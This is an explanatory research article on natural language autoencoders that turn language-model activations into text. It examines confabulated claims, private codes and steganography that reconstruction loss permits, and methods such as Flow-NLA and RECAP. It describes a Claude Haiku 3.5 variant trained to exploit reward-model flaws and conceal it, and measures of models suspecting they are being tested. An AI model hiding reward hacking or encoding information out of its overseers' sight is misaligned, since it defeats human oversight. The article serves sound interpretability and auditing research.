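FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always answering with the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 is no better than ignoring the description, and an FVE of 1 is perfect reconstruction.

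### Why the loss does not depend on what the words mean

If the verbalizer swapped "Russian" and "Arabic" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back, the rebuilt activations would not change, but a person would misread every description that mentioned either language.

The same holds for any reversible recoding c of the text. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. If V's text passes through c, and R first undoes c, the output is

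R(c⁻¹(c(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The squared error can't change, because the rebuilt vector is identical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in this objective constrains the NLA explanation z to be human-readable". They add that the text need not be related in meaning to the activation.

So the loss does not depend on what a description means to a reader, and limited space could make training favor unreadable text. A description has at most a few hundred tokens, and English uses many of them for grammar and repetition. A code that packed more information into the same space would get a lower loss than any readable text. In some of the team's early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose.

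### Detail hidden in translated maps

An older example is CycleGAN, the image-translation system from the brain-scan experiment, which has a second network that recovers the original image from the translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. They even included a pattern of black dots on a white roof, though that area was plain grey on the map.

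The map contained the missing detail as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding random noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the recovered photographs almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG ruined them. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests most of the hidden information was in the map's finest detail.

Many photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to recover any one of them. The recovery loss therefore penalized ordinary maps. The adversarial loss required only that the map look real, and a map with a faint pattern in it can still look real. As training continued, the second network also became more sensitive to faint changes, so the two networks were adapting to each other.

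### What keeps the text readable

NLA training starts from readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which training on the reconstruction loss then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

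During that second stage, a KL penalty favours readable text over garbled text that would reconstruct the activations equally well, because the starting verbalizer would almost never have written garbled text. But the penalty favours true statements only as much as the starting verbalizer did. Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text without seeing the activations, so they are guesses about what the activations contain.

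The team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The team still thinks enough further optimization would probably produce codes.

These tests would catch a code that depended on exact phrasing or word order, but not the swap of "Russian" and "Arabic", since a French translation would still name the wrong language.

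### Did the explanations help anyone?

The explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain, and scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On text classification, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for tracking progress than for showing that anyone needs an NLA.

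Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, which led researchers to suspect the training data. There they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

The team also ran an auditing game in which an AI agent had to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. When agents could search the pretraining documents that described the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

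*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. A second AI model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with an NLA than with the conversation alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help either.

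The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, along with everything else the prompt contains.

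They also checked four published case studies, including the Russian replies, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. That makes the cases weaker evidence that NLAs find things other methods would miss. An NLA might still help someone decide which guess to check first.

### How often the claims are false

NLA descriptions often contain false details about the text that the target model just read. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported about 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

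NLAs for open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four that Anthropic had released and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. This measure may be somewhat harsh, since a correct claim about what the model was about to write could also lack support in the text so far. But many errors were plainly made up. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

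Such claims may survive training because they help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt it most on average, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that the loss rewards closeness, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest.

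Suppose the squared error is 0.50 when a description mentions only Korean history, 0.40 when it also names the right chronicle, and 0.45 when it names a similar but wrong one. A verbalizer that can't identify the chronicle still scores better by guessing than by leaving it out. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing in much the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judged claims differently, so their results may not conflict. Neither result suggests that a lower loss will make the claims more accurate.

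### Information that squared error ignores

Lek and colleagues also show that the loss can ignore true and useful information. Given a description, many activations may be possible. If H is the actual activation and u is the reconstructor's guess, both of length 1, then

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2H·u

Averaging the loss over the possible activations replaces H with their mean μ, so the average loss of a guess depends on the activations only through μ. The best guess points in the direction of μ, and the lowest average loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖.

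Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The mean is zero, so the loss is 2. A correct description of "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the mean is still zero and the loss is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

The proposed fix, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards the verbalizer when the description helps remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to infer that the activation points east. The table compares the two kinds of training.

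| Target model | Squared error: classification accuracy | Squared error: false or unsupported claims | Flow-NLA: classification accuracy | Flow-NLA: false or unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 83.7% | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 77.8% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 77.5% | 81.3% | 78.4% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as informative and became more accurate, but most claims were still false or unsupported. The new reward still measures how well the text predicts the activation, so a false claim can increase the reward if it improves the prediction.

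### Training that starts from false summaries

If the reconstruction loss favoured true descriptions strongly enough, it should correct a model first trained on false ones. An independent experiment in July 2026 tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using deliberately false summaries that Claude wrote for the first stage of training.

| Starting summaries | FVE before reconstruction training | FVE after | Claims judged true after |
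| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but nearly everything it wrote was still false. During reconstruction training, the share of the ordinary NLA's claims that were true fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Training did remove useless text. A sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, added to every summary, disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim can help the reconstructor if it varies with the activation.

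A few true words may also account for much of the score. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup, so larger NLAs may depend less on the last word.

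### Gist and private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured the effect on reconstruction. The test covered 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

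This figure is a lower bound because the test misses a lot. In a control, a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The test also requires edits that change only the intended claim. One automatic editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were. Dingeto used another editor that changed only the intended claim 99% of the time.

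Changing whole descriptions showed what the reconstructor was using:

| Change to the description | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Remove function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Remove content words | 0.04 |

Most of the score comes from the general subject matter, and specific facts add little. Dingeto's other measurements suggest that many of those facts were barely present in the activation, in which case no verbalizer could have reported them reliably.

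A different failure appeared in small networks trained on simple template stories, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation could contain. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description wrongly placed her at a market with a mirror, but it still scored 0.94. The reconstructor had come to depend on the false words. Changing "mirror" to another wrong object lowered the score by 0.11, while changing the correct name, Mia, lowered it by only 0.01.

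Such *private codes* appeared in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This check can catch a code that survives paraphrasing. The stories used a small, fixed vocabulary, though, so the experiment shows that the loss permits these codes but not how common they are in NLAs for large models.

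### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, changes the target model so that chosen content is easier to read from its activations. During training, small linear predictors try to recover that content from an activation, and their errors count towards the model's loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The predictors are trained on correct answers, such as whether a given word appeared in the recent text. They take the activation as input directly, without a description in between, so there is no text in which a private code could form. To check the result, Dingeto trained new predictors, called *probes*, after the target had finished training.

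On the template stories, new probes recovered all of the chosen content. New verbalizers produced correct descriptions of it almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

The largest test used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. With 64 chosen words, probes ranked texts containing a word above texts without it 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% for an ordinary model. Language-modelling loss rose by 0.010, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20.

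The verbalizer improved less than the probes. Only about 45% of the words it claimed were in the text actually appeared there, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probes to check the verbalizer's claims. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the score barely fell. The probes still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

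This protection covers only the content that a developer chose in advance, and the RECAP model had no advantage on other words. The benefit mostly disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors, and the method can't help a model that has finished training. Most of the experiments had only one run, and none used a model close to Claude's size. A probe can show that an activation contains information, but the model may not use it to choose its answer.

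### Checking what an activation does

To test what the model uses, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed that way.

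An NLA can supply such a change. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a half-finished couplet mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme. This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, but it does not confirm the rest of the description, which contained invented quotations.

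Some claims are much harder to check, such as that a model privately suspects it is being tested. To measure this suspicion, the team read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description suggested the model was aware of a test. They flagged 26% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but under 1% of ordinary Claude conversations.

The 26% is not an estimate of how often the model suspects it is being tested. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, would flag about 40% of responses. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes errors on that scale unlikely there, and comparing the two settings is more informative than looking at either figure alone. The measure rose when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts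 more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing only a prompt's artificial style could produce the same pattern. The experiments support the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that it is a belief.

Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods. This worked well for the Russian replies, where researchers looked for the faulty data and found it. Without that search, a low reconstruction error would have given them no reason to believe the claim about Russian. Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice is hardest to follow for hidden goals and deception, where an outside check may not exist and people would most want to rely on the description.
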